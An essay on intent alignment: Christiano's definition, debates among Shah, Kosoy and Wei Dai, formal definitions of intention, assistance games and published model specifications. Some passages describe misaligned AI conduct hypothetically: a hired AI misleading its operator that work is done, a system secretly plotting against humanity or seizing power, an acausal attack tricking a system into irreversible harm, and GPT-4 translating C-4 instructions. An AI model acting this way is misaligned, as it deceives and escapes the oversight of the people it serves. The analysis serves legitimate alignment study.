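# Intent Alignment and Capability Robustness: Dividing the Problem of Good AI Behaviour into Motive and Competence

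## What it means to try to do what the operator wants

Researchers use the word "alignment" for several goals, some as broad as making AI turn out well. Paul Christiano (2018) proposed a narrow one in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*. An AI system A is aligned with an operator H, the person or body on whose behalf it acts, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Christiano later settled on the name "intent alignment". It concerns only what the system aims at, not how well it succeeds, so an aligned system can still fail to do what H wants.

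Christiano uses the example of a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction. They may know too little about the world to foresee a side effect, or too little about H to realize that H would mind it. They may even build an unaligned AI system while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned in all these cases. Teaching the assistant more about H would make them better at the job but, in his usage, not more aligned. He would say that engineers had solved the alignment problem if they built an AI system that tried as hard to do what its operator wants.

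### Apples and oranges

Suppose A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H really prefers oranges. Whether A is "trying to do what H wants" depends on how one reads the phrase. On what philosophers call the *de dicto* reading, A is trying to do what H wants, because A's aim is to do whatever H wants and A buys apples only because A thinks H wants them. On the *de re* reading, "what H wants" refers to the particular thing H in fact wants, which is oranges. A is not trying to get oranges, so on this reading A is not trying to do what H wants.

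Christiano intended the *de dicto* reading. He called the *de re* reading defensible, but it would make "alignment" include many problems about finding out what is right or what H prefers. He left those out because he thought them much less urgent and expected their solutions to involve quite different techniques. In the discussion under the essay, he withdrew this wording because he thought nobody should use a definition to settle which research matters most. He still thought the problems were different in kind and wanted to be able to discuss and work on them separately.

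The *de dicto* reading is less lenient than the apples example suggests, because trying to do what H wants includes trying to find out what H wants. An aligned A has to decide whether to ask H about the fruit, which depends on how much the choice matters to H, how confident A is in its guess, and how annoying H would find the question. A can get this wrong too, for instance by failing to see that H would not have minded an interruption. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, later pointed out that this resembles assistance games, mathematical models in which a machine keeps a probability distribution over what a person might want and gathers information by interacting with them. A system that is trying to help has reason to do the same, and Shah hoped that it could do so without the assumptions those models need, such as that the person's preferences never change.

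### What H wants

Christiano thought the phrase "what H wants" was even more problematic than "trying". For example, H might ask for grapefruit, having forgotten that it reacts badly with the pills H takes.

- H's passing wish is for grapefruit.
- H's idealized preference, the one H would have with the facts in view and time to think, is probably for some other fruit.
- What is truly good for H may be different again. Perhaps H, fully informed, would still choose the grapefruit and be wrong to.

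Wei Dai, a computer engineer, pressed Christiano on the difference, arguing that if H misunderstands H's own values and so wants A to do something harmful, A seems to satisfy the definition by doing harm. Christiano replied that he meant "want" as "some hard-to-define idealization", and that for him the words "truly" or "normatively" in front of "values" added only emphasis. This commits him to the idealized preference and to there being no gap between that preference and what H truly values. Whether there is such a gap depends partly on whether there are moral truths for H to miss. Wei Dai answered that most people take both "want" and "values" to mean someone's current understanding of what they want, and that readers would keep misreading the definition unless Christiano added an adjective.

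The choice affects whether buying the grapefruit counts as aligned. If A knows about the pills and buys the fruit without mentioning them, A has followed the instruction but is not aligned, because A has good reason to think that H would withdraw the request. If A doesn't know about the pills, the same purchase is an honest mistake.

Appealing to an operator's idealized wishes requires some account of how to idealize them. The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, which *alignment 1*, a set of teaching notes on a Stanford site, quotes at length. It is what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished to be, so far as our wishes then converge. The forum post *intent alignment seems incoherent* objects that a single person has many conflicting urges, so a system reflecting on them will find no stable intent and will have to settle the trade-offs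 somehow. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and rejects treating preferences as basic at all. It disputes, among other things, the assumption that human behaviour roughly maximizes a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. If people have no such ranking, there may be nothing definite for reflection to work from.

Christiano does not claim to know exactly what "trying to do what the operator wants" means. He regards clarifying the phrase as part of the alignment problem, and says that nobody will be able to build an aligned system without more clarity. He came closest to a formula in a separate exchange with Wei Dai, where he described an ideal case in which a system with unlimited computing power and perfect information about the operator would output the best decisions according to the operator's "preferences". He put the word in brackets as a stand-in for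 a concept that nobody had yet defined, covering the operator's enlightened preferences, beliefs and way of making decisions.

Intending something is different from achieving it, and what H tells A to do can differ from H's actual goals. Combining these two distinctions gives four conditions, shown here with the grapefruit example.

| | A intends it | A achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| **What H asks A to do** | A sets out for grapefruit and finds the shop shut | A brings grapefruit |
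| **H's true goals** | A looks for a fruit that is safe with the pills, and picks badly | A brings a fruit that is safe and that H likes |

"Intent alignment" names the left-hand column, but writers differ on whether it covers both rows. Some use it only for the top row, which leaves the intention to serve H's true goals without a name. The bottom row can also be treated as a special case of the top one, in which H wants A to work out H's true goals and pursue them. Christiano's idealized "want" has much the same effect. The rows still differ, however, when H has a goal but does not want A's help with it. If H is doing a crossword, A could serve the goal of finishing it by filling in the answers, but H does not want A to do that.

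### What counts as trying

Christiano thinks it is a mistake to infer what a machine is trying to do from the objective used to train it. He compares this to humans. Natural selection optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that a person's motive is to maximize it. People who use contraception, for example, are not failing at what they are trying to do. The objective explains how the motives came about, but the motives can be quite different from it.

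Christiano notes that if an assistant cannot recognize H or communicate with H, it may be meaningless to ask whether the assistant is aligned with H. This applies to very simple systems, such as a program that reads handwritten digits on envelopes. The program turns pixels into one of ten labels. It has no representation of a person with wishes and cannot receive messages from one. We can measure how often it is right, but saying that it is "trying" to label the digits as the post office wants doesn't help us predict what it will do.

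In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) define intention for an agent that has beliefs about how its actions cause outcomes and a utility function over those outcomes. The agent intends to affect an outcome by its action if some alternative action would be at least as good once that outcome was fixed at the value the original action would have given it. In other words, if the agent already had what it was after, it would have no reason to prefer that action. Only the smallest set of outcomes that passes this test counts, which excludes side effects. To intend a particular result, the agent must also regard it as the best of the results it thought possible. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the death if the patient dies on the table,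 because the surgeon thought survival was possible and better.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a fault in the last step. Their example is a recommender algorithm that gains utility whenever a user keeps watching. Its best outcome is for the user to fall asleep with the app running, which the algorithm cannot bring about. Under the earlier definition the algorithm intends the user to watch only when the user has fallen asleep, because that is the best case. Ward and colleagues require instead that the agent's own decision cause the outcome, in the agent's model of the world. Their central condition is an inequality:

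E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as π would have made it]

Here π is the policy the agent follows, π′ is another policy it could have followed, U is its utility and Y is a set of outcomes. E is the expected value under the agent's own beliefs. If the inequality holds, and holds for no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances, then the agent followed π in order to cause Y.

**Example – the trip to the shop**

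A is certain that H likes apples. A gets a utility of 1 if H is pleased and 0 if not, and loses 0.1 by going to the shop. Going is therefore worth 0.9 to A, and staying at home is worth 0. If H would be pleased whatever A did, staying at home would be worth 1, which is more than 0.9, so A would have no reason to go. The inequality therefore holds, and A went to the shop intending to please H. The calculation uses A's beliefs, so the result is the same even though H prefers oranges and the trip fails.

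System B gets a utility of 1 if there are apples in H's kitchen, whatever H thinks of them. It makes the same trip, with the same loss of utility. If H were certain to be pleased anyway, B would still go, because staying at home would still give it a utility of 0, so B did not intend to please H.

A and B do the same thing, and the definition tells them apart by what each would do if circumstances changed. It can also distinguish a system's aim from its training objective. In 2022, researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin, using levels where the coin was always at the far right. As Ward and colleagues recount, when the researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Guaranteeing the coin did not change what the agent did, so getting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for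 running. An agent that the researchers trained with coins in many places did change course to collect them. By the same test, the digit reader is not trying to please anyone, because its output depends only on the pixels and would stay the same even if somebody guaranteed that the letter would arrive.

These definitions are precise once someone has specified the model, but their results depend heavily on that specification. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist choosing between two programmes. One supports five schools and four clinics, and the other supports two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him and running either programme costs 1, so he picks the first, which is worth 8, over the second, which is worth 6. If five schools were guaranteed, the second programme would be worth 9 and he would switch. If four clinics were guaranteed, he would stay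 with the first. So if we compare his choice with every alternative, he intended only to support schools, which is absurd. If we compare it only with doing nothing, he intended to support both, because he would stop only if both were guaranteed. The definition does not determine which comparison to make. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that intentions depend on the model, and that people may disagree about which model is right.

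### Help for hire

Christiano's definition doesn't specify why A is trying to do what H wants. A might care about H's wishes, or it might have struck a bargain. For example, an AI system that cares only about paperclips might work for H in return for a wage that it spends on paperclips. While the arrangement lasts, the system is trying to do what H wants.

The shopping example shows how the two kinds of helper differ. Suppose system C cares only about a wage worth 1, which H pays when pleased. If H is certain to be pleased, the wage is certain too, and C stays at home. By the test, C intended to please H, since Ward and colleagues' definition covers means as well as ends. If instead the wage is guaranteed but H's pleasure is not, C still stays at home, while A, who cares about H's wishes and not about wages, goes to the shop. C therefore intends to please H only as long as its wage depends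 on doing so. C also has as much reason to make H believe that the job is done as to do it, so its good intentions extend only to what H can check.

A system can share H's goals in more than one way. In the *de re* sense, it has the same preferences as H but holds them for its own reasons. If H starts to prefer pears to oranges, this system keeps buying oranges. A system that shares H's goals in the *de dicto* sense aims to do what H wants, so it switches to pears.

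How hard alignment seems depends heavily on which kind of helper is enough. A system with its own copy of H's values may need a very close match, because a powerful optimizer can turn a small error in its goals into a large loss. A hired system can have different values, provided it gains more from keeping agreements than from breaking them. Those who favour hiring argue that even very capable AI systems could work for wages and buy what they want, that seizing power is risky and wasteful, and that systems which will one day be obsolete themselves have reason to uphold the property of the weak. The usual reply is that a system far more capable than any human would have nothing to gain from trading with humans. This seems to be the weak point of the arrangement. Christiano's definition does not specify how long a system must keep trying to do what the operator wants, which matters to any operator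 who relies on it.

### Where error ends and another goal begins

In A's case the mistake was small and the motive was given. With a real system an observer has to work out both, and Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, doubted that this was possible. In the discussion under Christiano's essay, she gave the example of inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers from a person's behaviour a reward function, or score for outcomes, which a machine can maximize. The method relies on assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects their wishes. If the assumptions are poor and the machine infers an entirely wrong reward function, it might be trying to do what the user wants and be mistaken about what that is, or it might be pursuing something unrelated. Kosoy could see no way to distinguish the two. She argued that intent alignment seems to depend on our interpretation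 of what an algorithm does and not only on the algorithm.

She also made the point more generally. Designers could give an agent a symbol for "true reward", stipulate that it means whatever the user truly wants, and have the agent maximize it. The agent would then be intent-aligned by definition, and anything terrible it did would count as an innocent mistake. But without built-in assumptions connecting the symbol to evidence about the user, such an agent "can be anything at all", so its safety depends entirely on those assumptions.

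Shah replied that whether the learning machine is intent-aligned depends on the details, but that the machine Kosoy described is not. He thought it especially clear that it is not corrigible, meaning roughly that it does not accept correction from its operator. He admitted that the notion was fuzzy, but held that with full information about a situation it is usually fairly clear whether a system is aligned, and that this judgement can also consider what the system would do in other situations. He agreed that the judgement involves interpretation, but thought that an interpretation can still be good evidence about whether a system is safe. On assumptions, he answered that Kosoy's own preferred approach, which seeks mathematical guarantees of performance, relies on them just as heavily.

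Shah did not explain why the machine fails, but his mention of corrigibility suggests a reason. The apple-buyer will switch to oranges if it is told that H prefers them, but a machine that has inferred a reward function once and for all will carry on, because its goal no longer refers to H. Christiano made a similar distinction when Wei Dai asked how serious an error could be before a system stopped "trying". A system that fails to notice that an action is morally terrible has made a moral error but is still aligned. A system that secretly plots to kill everyone is not aligned, and its secrecy is evidence that it knows H would object.

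These tests settle the extreme cases. A harder case is a machine that keeps learning from H but has a faulty model of people, so it reads H's protests as encouragement and revises its estimate of what H wants in the wrong direction. It responds to H, hides nothing and does not know that H objects. By Christiano's test it is making an honest mistake, but for H it may be no better than a machine with a goal of its own. Shah conceded that intent alignment "passes the buck" to the problem of defining "trying" or corrigibility, and Christiano acknowledged that there may be no sharp division between success and failure.

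Applying the formal definitions to a real system raises the same difficulty. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. They could explain this in two ways. Perhaps the model had not recognized what the instructions were for until the request named the explosive, in which case it had made a mistake about the facts. Or perhaps it knew all along, and the new wording changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. The definitions give a clear answer only after the observer has decided what the system believed, and the two transcripts were not enough to determine that.

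## Starting from motives or starting from a definition of the goal

An engineer who doubts that anyone can read a system's motives may prefer the older approach to AI safety, which first states exactly what a system should do and then looks for a way to build one that does it. In the discussion under Christiano's essay, Rohin Shah called this the definition-optimization decomposition. He preferred the approach he took Christiano to be proposing, which is to first build a system that is trying to do what we want and then make it competent enough to succeed. He called this the motivation-competence decomposition.

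### Defining the goal

The fullest attempt to start from a definition of the goal is ambitious value learning. As Shah describes it in *What is ambitious value learning?*, a machine infers from human behaviour a utility function that captures what humans care about, then maximizes it. The plan is ambitious because the machine is supposed to outperform people. A machine that only imitates people can at best match them, but one that has learned what they want may find better ways to achieve it.

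At this stage the scheme only has to determine, in theory, how the system should act. It doesn't have to be practical, so Shah allows unlimited computing power and any data one likes. Researchers might, for example, put a person in an arbitrarily complicated simulation, with false memories of their life so far, and record what the person does.

Even with a perfect definition of the goal, the optimization half of the problem would therefore remain. With limited data, a machine might start acting on its utility function before it had finished learning that function. The function might stop being valid in conditions that differ from those where the machine learned it. The machine might also settle on a mediocre function, or on mediocre actions under a good one, because its search got stuck.

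Even unlimited data would not settle what people want, because people make mistakes, and the machine needs a model of those mistakes before it can infer a goal from behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* sets out the most common model, called Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, E[U(c)] is its expected utility, and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. If β is zero, they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. Someone who nearly always picks oranges over apples seems, on this model, to value oranges more. But if we reverse the signs of both U and β, the formula gives exactly the same probabilities. The data therefore fit a person who hates oranges and reliably chooses what they hate just as well as a person who likes oranges and chooses well. Nobody would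 believe the first of these accounts, but we reject it because of what we already assume about people. A general preference for simpler explanations does not rule it out either.

Wei Dai raised a different problem with the simulated lives. Someone who had lived a different life would be a different person with different values, so the recordings might not reveal any single, complete utility function. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are now, with their real memories. He added that if this was not good enough, the objection would count against every scheme in which an AI maximizes expected utility.

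### Shah's reasons for starting with motives

Shah thought the motivation half contains the major, urgent difficulty. A system that is trying to help will make mistakes, but he thought it was much less likely to cause something like human extinction. It might still do so by building an unaligned successor. In the older division, both halves are dangerous, because the definition may be wrong and a system with the right definition may still fail when conditions change.

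He also pointed out that people seem to manage the motivation half. He could easily imagine a person sincerely trying to help him, but not one who knew how to work out the ideal behaviour for his goals, or who could carry out the best behaviour for an arbitrary goal. This is good evidence that a mind can be well-meaning without solving either half of the older problem. It is weaker evidence that engineers can train a machine to be well-meaning, since people don't acquire their motives the way machines do.

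The motivation approach also leaves room for human input. In the definition approach, the goal is complete before the system starts work, so an operator who answers questions or changes their mind is awkward to fit in. A system that is trying to help has a reason to consult the operator as it works. Shah compared such a system to an employee. Most employees have a sense of what they can decide for themselves and what they should take to their manager.

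Two of his reasons were more practical. He thought it easier to ask about motives when a system has only modest abilities, though not when it is as simple as the digit reader. He also noted that researchers had long modelled AI systems as expected utility maximizers, with many negative results and few positive ones.

### When a small error does great harm

Shah's remaining reason for dividing the problem into motives and competence was that errors do less damage that way. He appealed to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people or machines aim at it directly. He argued that if the definition of the goal is even slightly wrong, the outcome can be very bad. With motives and competence, he expected things to get worse more gradually.

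**Example – ten units**

H has ten units of effort to divide between two goods, x and y. The true value to H is the square root of xy, so H needs some of each. Someone has written a definition of the goal that measures only x.

| Units given to x | Units given to y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.90 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.58 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.00 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.00 |

A machine that maximizes x keeps moving units until it reaches the last row of the table, where the true value is 0. H loses only 0.10 from moving the first unit but 3 from moving the last. A weak machine that could move only two units would do little harm, so the definition might look good until a more capable machine used it.

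A slightly wrong definition is not always this dangerous. Suppose the definition included both goods but gave x too much weight, for instance by using x^0.6 × y^0.4. A perfect maximizer would then choose six units of x and four of y, and H would lose only 0.10. The disaster comes from omitting y altogether. Such omissions are still likely, because a definition of everything people care about would be very long.

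Now suppose that agent D has no fixed definition and is trying to do what H wants, but is certain that H wants only x. D also gives all ten units to x, and the true value is again 0. D's good intentions make no difference to this decision, and because D is certain, nothing H says will change that belief.

D does better only if it has some doubt about what H wants. Suppose it moves one unit at a time and H objects when there are seven units of x and three of y. The objection gives D a reason to stop, because it is evidence about what H wants. The machine that maximizes x has no such reason, because an objection does not change how much x there is. D's advantage also depends on H noticing the mistake before D does something irreversible. If D moves everything at once and nobody can restore y, H has lost everything, even if D sincerely regrets the mistake.

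Shah hoped that errors in the motive itself would also tend to correct themselves. He was drawing on Christiano's idea of a basin of attraction around corrigibility, in which a system that is mostly willing to accept correction would help its operator correct the remaining errors in its motive. Shah said this depends a lot on what a "slightly worse" motive means, but he was optimistic.

### The costs

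Shah conceded that his division is imprecise and informal, whereas the older one can use the mathematics of expected utility, and that so little work had been done on his that progress was not assured. He expected many researchers to object that any sufficiently intelligent system will act as if it is maximizing some utility function, so the old problems will return whatever engineers start from. He did not find this objection convincing. His series *Value Learning* begins with the difficulties of ambitious value learning and then examines whether the arguments for utility functions are sound.

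Wei Dai raised a further problem, that solutions to the two halves may not fit together. Suppose engineers solve the motivation half by building a perfect imitation of a human who wants to help H. The imitation is only as competent as a human, and there is no obvious way to make it more competent. A utility function is easier to reuse, because engineers could put the same function into more and more powerful maximizers. Shah accepted this, agreeing that nobody could define "motive" precisely enough for one team to work on competence without knowing how another team had solved motivation. He hoped to solve motivation first and leave competence for later, because he thought solving motivation would deal with most of the problem.

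Christiano doubted that the older division was much cleaner. He argued that even AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that is designed to maximize its reward, can put considerable effort into other things when it seems to "know" that no reward will follow. He also thought that researchers could probably get acceptable definitions of what we value, but he had mostly stopped working on them because they no longer seemed directly useful. If he is right, someone could complete the definition half of the problem and still have most of the hard work left.

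### Kosoy's case for starting with the definition

Vanessa Kosoy defended the older division, partly because she thought the idea of intent, or what a machine is "trying" to do, was too vague to build a theory on. She illustrated this with her own proposal, dialogic reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns what a user wants by asking questions. She listed fourteen features of it, including ways to handle inconsistent answers, debate about what the questions mean, and a confidence threshold for risky actions. If intent alignment is an easier goal than full safety, a smaller set of these features should be enough for it, but Kosoy could not tell which ones.

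She also argued that a system with good intentions can still do harm if it reasons badly. Competence has several dimensions, so a system may plan far better than any human and still be poor at judging which theories about the world to believe. Such a system can, by honest mistake, make sophisticated plans that are catastrophic for the user.

**Example – Alpha and the simulation**

Alpha is a superhuman AI system trying to help its user. One theory it considers is that its world is a simulation run by another agent, Beta. The simulation would have looked exactly like Earth so far, so nothing Alpha has seen counts against the theory. At a time Beta chose, the simulation would start to differ from Earth in a way that made some irreversible action look like the right way to help the user. Alpha believes the theory and takes the action. But Alpha is really on Earth, where the action is disastrous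 for the user and useful to Beta.

Kosoy calls this an acausal attack because Beta never has to send Alpha anything. Alpha only has to take the theory seriously and reason about what an agent like Beta would do. One could say either that Alpha meant well and was tricked or that it was carrying out Beta's plan.

Shah agreed that this could happen in theory but thought it would be surprising, especially if engineers had trained Alpha to accept correction. If Alpha can predict that the user would forbid the action, a corrigible Alpha would not take it, and an Alpha that took it anyway would be hard to call intent-aligned. Kosoy replied that Alpha might predict the opposite, because the user in Beta's simulation would approve. The real user might approve too, after being manipulated, and the simulation theory could undermine whatever defences Alpha had against manipulation.

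Her own solution is to prove a limit on what she calls subjective regret. Regret is the value a system loses compared with the best it could have done, and subjective regret measures this loss using the system's prior, the beliefs its designers give it at the start. Kosoy would choose a prior on which some actions are always safe in the short term, such as leaving the environment alone and asking the user suitably restricted questions. No theory the prior allows could then force Alpha to act without consulting the user, so the prior would exclude Beta's theory.

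Shah asked why designers could not give the same prior to an intent-aligned system. Kosoy said that they could, but that intent alignment alone would then not be enough. Shah also argued that Kosoy's own approach relies just as heavily on assumptions. Kosoy answered that a proof would show which assumptions are sufficient, and that researchers would have to use physics, cognitive science and experiments on machine learning to determine whether those assumptions are realistic.

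This answer seems right but incomplete. Anyone can check a written list of assumptions, which good intentions do not provide. But researchers would not discover the failures through a proof alone. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* points out that they would have to rule out the strange failure modes directly before they had any chance of proving such a limit. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy still described her protocol for learning a user's values as "hypothesized".

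The two also disagreed about where confidence in safety comes from. Shah described engineers who prove that a bridge will withstand wind and traffic, but their model ignores resonance and the bridge falls down. He thought that in practice people mostly trust bridges because of tests. Kosoy replied that resonance follows from the equations of motion, so a good theory can include it even if the designers never thought of it. She agreed that tests matter, but said that the losses from trial and error would be too great with a spacecraft bound for Mars or a superintelligent machine, and that engineers need theory to know what they can safely conclude from the tests they do run. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, justifies theoretical work on similar grounds, noting that a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely in a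 different setting.

Shah finally questioned whether this danger should be a priority. He said the first very capable systems might not think about simulations at all, or it might be impossible to make the theory convincing enough. He saw no reason to think this danger more likely than a system pursuing a goal that people do not share. Kosoy answered that even an unlikely danger can be urgent if it is serious enough and would take a long time to address.

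Shah then offered an analogy. Someone will flip a fair coin 21 times, and you have to say whether there were more heads than tails. You can build a machine that has a 1% chance of misreading each flip, or you can try to build a perfect machine, with only a 50% chance of finishing it in time. The imperfect machine gives the right answer about 97% of the time. Trying to build the perfect one gives the right answer 75% of the time, because you have to guess if it isn't ready.

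The analogy shows why a less thorough method can be the better bet, but it assumes that the remaining errors are small, independent and unlikely to add up. Kosoy's example deliberately violates this assumption, since Beta chooses the moment when a single error does the most damage. Their disagreement is therefore largely about what kind of errors a well-meaning system would still make.

### Assistance games

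Assistance games, which Shah likened to a system that is trying to help, combine parts of both approaches. In the standard form, a human and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. The machine acts to maximize its expected reward, given what it has learned from the human so far. Like the definition approach, this uses the mathematics of expected utility. But the machine's goal is whatever the human's reward turns out to be, which is close to trying to do what H wants in Christiano's sense.

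The ten units can serve as a small game of this kind. Suppose the machine gives a probability of 90% to the theory that H values only x, and 10% to the true theory that H values the square root of xy. It should then choose x and y to maximize

0.9x + 0.1√(xy)

If it cannot consult H, it gives about 9.97 units to x and almost nothing to y. The true value is about 0.55, barely above the 0 that D achieved. Uncertainty alone helps little when the machine assigns most of its probability to a false hypothesis.

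The machine does much better if it can learn from H. If it asks first, it expects 9.5 on average, because it gets 10 if H wants only x and 5 if H wants both. Without asking, it expects about 9.03. It should therefore ask whenever the question itself takes away less than about 0.47 in value, and H's answer then raises the true value to 5. The question would be worth only about 0.05 if the machine were 99% sure, and nothing if it were certain.

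The machine can also learn from a protest. Suppose H would protest against moving units away from y with 80% probability if H wanted both goods, and with 5% probability if H wanted only x. After one protest, the machine's probability that H wants both rises from 10% to 64%. It should then choose about 7.45 units of x and 2.55 of y, which have a true value of about 4.36.

Assistance games explain why a helpful machine would ask questions, but they also have the weakness that Kosoy identified. The designers have to specify which reward functions the machine considers and how people behave under each of them. If the machine gives a probability of zero to the idea that y matters, no number of protests will raise that probability. If its model of protests is wrong, it will misinterpret them. Shah accepted that assistance games and Kosoy's regret bounds both "pass the buck", because they need a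 well-specified set of possible rewards or beliefs to start from.

### A written specification

AI companies now write long documents describing how their models should behave, which might look like a return to the definition approach. Anthropic, for example, publishes a constitution for its Claude models. An earlier version was a list of separate principles, one of which, according to Fortune (2026), was to choose the least racist or sexist response. A principle like that defines the right output but not the model's reasons for producing it.

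*Claude's Constitution*, the version Anthropic published in January 2026, concentrates on motives. It generally favours "good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures", partly because rules may fail to anticipate a situation. By good values it means real care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them skilfully, rather than a fixed set of correct values. This is the opposite of giving a machine a finished utility function, and it includes both halves of Shah's division, a motive and the competence to act on it.

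The motive differs somewhat from the one in Christiano's definition, however, because a system with its own ethical motives may sometimes refuse to do what its operator wants. In this respect the document is closer to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which proposes that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, whatever a particular user prefers.

Anthropic's constitution still defines some behaviour directly. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that it includes hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledges that specific rules can make a model's actions more predictable. In the ten-unit example, a rule could help even a well-meaning agent. If D had to give at least two units to each good, H would never lose more than 1, however mistaken D was about the goods' value. But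 whoever wrote the rule would have to know that both goods mattered.

Anthropic's use of the document also resembles the older approach, because the company first describes the character it wants and then tries to train a model that has it. Azar reports that the training uses the constitution to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. Anthropic admits in the preface that Claude's behaviour might not always match the ideals described. The ranking can also go wrong, because it can reward only the signs of good motives that show up in a response. If it misses something important, as the measure of x missed y, the training does nothing to preserve it. A company that aims for good motives therefore still has to describe them correctly and find a training method that produces them.

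## How the mistakes of a well-meaning system are classified

When a system does something its operator did not want, its makers have to decide whether to correct its motives or improve its competence. If we add poor execution to the honest mistakes in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the main kinds are:

- misunderstanding an instruction, as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files
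- not foreseeing a side effect, as when an agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a power cut
- foreseeing an effect but not knowing that the operator would mind, as when A throws out old newspapers that H was keeping
- carrying out a sound plan badly, as when an assistant understands a question about a medicine but gives the wrong dose
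- failing to ask, as when A could have checked whether H wanted apples or oranges and didn't.

The desktop and dose examples come from the October edition of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave. The power grid example comes from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy. Its first author, Rohin Shah, also defended starting with motives. Errors about what is right could go on the list too, but they raise separate difficulties.

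A different piece of knowledge would have prevented each of the first three mistakes. Knowing more about its operator would not have helped the grid agent, which needed a maintenance record. A needed to know something about H, not more about newspapers. Preventing the wrong dose may require no new knowledge, only more care or skill in using what the assistant already knows.

Often the system lacks the knowledge because nobody gave it access. Shah and colleagues point out that medical staff pass on important information by talking to each other, so a system that reads only the digital records may make bad decisions. A system that splits a large problem into nested parts can create the same gap for itself, because it may work on one part without knowing the goals and constraints of the whole. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar point about ordinary conversations,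 where the assistant rarely knows the user's full situation or what the user will do with the answer. In many of these cases the system could get the missing information by asking.

### The decision to ask

Suppose A is 80% confident that H wants apples. A wrong guess would cost H 10, and a question would cost 1 in delay and annoyance. If A guesses, the expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2. If A asks, the loss is 1, so A should ask. More generally, A should ask when

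(1 − p) × L > c

Here p is A's confidence in its best guess, L is the loss from a wrong guess, and c is the loss from asking the question. If L is 10 and c is 1, A should ask whenever it is less than 90% confident.

This assumes that A will understand H's answer correctly. If there is a 5% chance that A will misunderstand it, the total expected loss from asking is 1.5, which is still lower than from guessing. At 10% it is 2, the same as from guessing, so A gains nothing by asking.

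A can also make a wrong guess less harmful. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails. The assistant offers to archive them instead and to show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. If H could undo a wrong guess with a loss of 3, the expected loss from guessing would be only 0.6, and A should go ahead without asking.

The formula treats each question separately, but questions affect one another. OpenAI warns that an assistant that asks for confirmation of trivial actions may teach users to approve everything automatically, which would make even the important questions useless. It therefore wants the assistant and the user to agree at the start on which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. An assistant planning a business trip to London would put its assumptions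 and a budget of $4,000 into one message before booking anything. If a job involved ten choices like the one about fruit, the expected cost would be 20 for guessing every time and 10 for asking every time, but might be only 3 for a single message covering all ten.

A system can fail to ask for quite different reasons.

**Example – three assistants that guess**

The true figures are the same as before, so each assistant ought to ask.

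F believes that H hates interruptions, so it assigns a loss of 3 to asking a question. It guesses because the expected loss from guessing is only 2.

G knows that H would hardly mind being asked, but it wants only to finish quickly and gives H's loss no weight. G therefore counts the loss from a wrong guess as 0, while asking would cause a small delay, so it guesses.

J also has its facts right, but it gives H's loss only 40% of its proper weight. It compares 0.8 with 1, and guesses.

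F makes an error of competence. It cares fully about H and guesses only because it has one number wrong. G has a fault of motive, which better information about H will not correct. J has the same fault to a lesser degree.

F and J are easy to confuse because both start asking questions when the stakes rise. F asks once a wrong guess would do more than 15 units of harm, and J asks once it would do more than 12.5. An observer who saw only that they became more careful might conclude that both simply overestimated how annoying questions are. But if H says convincingly that a question would do only 1 unit of harm, F will ask about the fruit and J still won't.

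### Negligence, recklessness and wilful ignorance

Failures are hardest to sort into motive and competence when they fall between honest error and bad intent. People who judge human conduct recognize several faults of this kind. A reckless person sees a risk and takes it without good reason. A negligent person fails to see a risk that reasonable care would have revealed. A wilfully ignorant person suspects an unwelcome fact and avoids finding out whether it is true.

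J is reckless because it knowingly accepts a one-in-five chance of getting the wrong fruit, and it does so because it gives too little weight to H's loss. Recklessness is therefore mostly a fault of motive. Taking the same risk would not be a fault if H were in such a hurry that a question really meant a loss of 3 for H, since a system that cared fully about H would then take it too.

Christiano's definition does not specify how much weight J must give to what H wants to count as trying to do it. In the example, J needs a weight of more than a half to behave well, but this threshold depends on the numbers. If the loss from a wrong guess were 100, J would ask even with a weight of 40%, because it would compare 8 with 1. A half-hearted helper may therefore do well when mistakes are plainly serious, but badly when they are small or it thinks they are small.

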